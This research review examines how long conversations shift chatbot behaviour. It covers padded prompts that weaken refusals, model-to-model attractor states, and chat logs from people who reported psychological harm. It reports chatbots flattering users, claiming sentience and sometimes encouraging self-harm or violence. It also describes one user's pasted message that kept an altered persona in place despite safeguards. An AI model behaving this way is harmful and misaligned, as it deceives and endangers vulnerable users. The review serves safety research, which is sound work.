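Refusals did not weaken in every model, as they would if padding simply diluted the harmful request. Two of the results are hard to interpret, though, because the models also became much worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok's lower refusal rate therefore didn't make it more useful to an attacker, since at that context length it could no longer finish even a harmless task. A confused model might also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, which the researchers suspect happened in some cases.

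DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to the pattern that would worry a developer. Its scores on harmful tasks rose and its refusals fell while it could still do the work, but the change was small.

Padding after the task also differs from a real long session, where the history comes before the latest request. When Hadeliya and colleagues put the padding first, performance on harmful tasks fell more slowly in the two models they compared. Their main refusal figures don't cover that arrangement.

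### Models in conversation with each other

A long session may also be between two models, with no human user. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, pairs of models, either two copies of the same model or two different ones, debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The researchers used a separate model to convert each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers. They call the result a latent space, but it contains no activations from the debating models.

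Copies of each model started in a region of this space shared with other models, then moved towards an area specific to that model. This also happened when the researchers dropped the supporter and opponent roles. These areas, where a model's conversations tend to end up whatever the topic, are called "attractors".

The main score for how distinct the areas are is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between the endpoints of model A and those of its nearest neighbor B by the spread of A's own endpoints. If W is a model's spread and μ its average endpoint, the score works out as

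1 + W(B) / W(A) + ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖² / W(A)

The researchers treat scores above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula can't give a score below 1. Two models with the same average endpoint and spread would score 2. The published scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and five of the eight are below 2.1. The plotted paths and repeated runs are better evidence that the areas differ.

When different models debated, each shifted towards its partner, but not equally. Claude Haiku pulled other models towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. In the simulated therapy and philosophy conversations, a language model played the user, so some of the movement that Lu and colleagues measured could have come from that model's style. They found the same pattern with three different simulated users, so the simulated user's style is less likely to explain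 all of the movement.

*Attractor States* summarizes an extreme case reported by Anthropic, in which copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to nearly wordless symbols in more than 90% of conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies. If every reply strengthened a trait by 10%, the trait would be 6.7 times as strong after 20 replies. The topics resemble those that lowered the projection in Lu and colleagues' conversations, but the summary describes only what the models wrote, not their activations. Neither these conversations nor the debates contained harmful requests, so they are not evidence about refusals.

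### Chat logs of people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. These logs, described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, are the closest real counterpart to the simulated emotional conversations. They came from a survey, a support group and journalists, and all those kept showed signs of delusional thinking. One participant died by suicide.

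The researchers wrote 28 codes for features of messages, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had Gemini 3 Flash apply them to all 391,562 messages. On a sample, Gemini's labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The researchers didn't record activations, and couldn't have for GPT-4o, which wrote most of the replies, because its weights are not public.

| | Lu and colleagues' simulations | Logs from Moore and colleagues |
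|---|---|---|
| User | A language model playing a person | 19 people who reported harm |
| Chatbot | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Mostly GPT-4o, some GPT-5 |
| Length | Up to 15 turns | Median of 14 messages, but hundreds of conversations for some users |
| Measured | Projection on the Assistant Axis | Codes applied to the text |
| Comparison group | Coding and writing conversations | None |

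About half of the logs included discussions of whether the AI was sentient, and every participant expressed some bond with the chatbot. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and described the user or the conversation as having grand significance in 37.5%. Qwen behaved similarly in Lu and colleagues' examples, calling one user a pioneer of AI consciousness and presenting itself to another as their only companion.

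The similarity makes it plausible that these users' chatbots had also moved away from the assistant end of the axis. But some of the behavior may be part of the assistant persona. More than 70% of chatbot messages received at least one code for sycophancy, which includes summarizing what the user has just said and affirming it. Many chatbots do both in ordinary conversations, so these behaviors are poor evidence that the model had left its assistant persona. Claims of sentience and declarations of love are better evidence.

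Some of the changes also resembled the effects of role-play instructions more than drift. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that message into many new conversations, so even a short conversation could start with the altered character already in place. Another user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

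The chatbots' responses to messages expressing a crisis are the one direct test of safeguards in the logs. Moore and colleagues checked these messages by hand and found 69 that expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 that expressed violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives the share in which it encouraged or facilitated violence as 33.3% in one part and 17% in another.

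These failures are serious, but we need a comparison to tell whether the long context caused them. Researchers could send the same 151 messages to the same model without the earlier conversation and count how often it responds well. If it did much better, the context would be responsible, whether or not the activations had shifted.

Longer conversations contained more of the worrying messages. After a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the model, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues say their results are correlations. Such messages could keep people talking, or people who are already very involved could send them more often.

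### What the logs suggest about the build-up

Two other analyses ask how harmful content carries over from one message to the next. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, propose that a model's next answer depends on

x = C · (D − B)

where C is the average activation over the conversation so far, and D and B are the average activations for undesirable and desirable phrases. When x is positive, the model should give the undesirable answer straight away. They did read activations to test this formula, but in small models that received single questions, such as whether the Earth is flat.

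Their analysis of the Stanford logs uses Moore and colleagues' text codes instead. Across 207,443 chatbot messages, a message was more likely to contain harmful content when a larger share of the earlier conversation was harmful (odds ratio 4.7) and when the previous user message contained harmful content (2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference (1.04). Johnson and Huo published the theory behind these predictions in April 2025, almost a year before the logs came out, so they didn't fit it to these data.

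Their conclusion that the pattern rules out competing explanations, including one in which only the latest message matters, is too strong. An odds ratio depends on the units of its predictor, and a share that runs from 0 to 1 isn't on the same scale as a yes-or-no variable, so the larger ratio need not mean the larger influence. Length could also matter indirectly if long conversations accumulate more harmful content, and the regression would miss this effect because it holds that content fixed. A delusional topic that persists would also produce the same association without any change in the model.

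*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a statistical model of mutual influence to chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking. In that model, users have a strong but short-lived effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's earlier messages have a lasting effect on its later ones, which was the largest influence over time. The paper's "latent states" are estimated from the logs and are not activations.

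This finding seems to differ from Lu and colleagues' result that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message. Both can hold if a chatbot's earlier claims shape what the user writes next. A user who has heard for weeks that the chatbot is conscious will send messages that treat it as conscious, and each one could lower the projection even if the model retains nothing of its earlier position. The two studies also measured different things, since a model might keep endorsing a false belief in an ordinary assistant's tone.

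### How often it happens, and who could measure more

None of the collections of harmed users shows how common these cases are. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) rated delusions as present in 102 of 185 real-world reports, but this 55% share covers only people who reported harm and leaves out those who used chatbots without harm. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests need long conversations that reflect how vulnerable people use chatbots, since general collections of chat logs don't cover these situations.

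Developers are much better placed to measure both frequency and activations because they have the conversations and the weights. The improvements OpenAI has reported in long conversations about suicide and harm to others are in behavior. Google DeepMind uses activation probes in Gemini, but the ones Kramár and colleagues describe detect requests for help with cyberattacks and don't measure persona.

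Outside researchers could start by feeding the existing logs to an open model one turn at a time, recording the projection on the Assistant Axis for each chatbot message, and checking whether it falls before the first claim of sentience or the first encouragement of self-harm. Equally long logs from users who came to no harm would serve as the control. The projections would describe the open model rather than GPT-4o, which wrote the messages, but OpenAI could run the same replay on GPT-4o.
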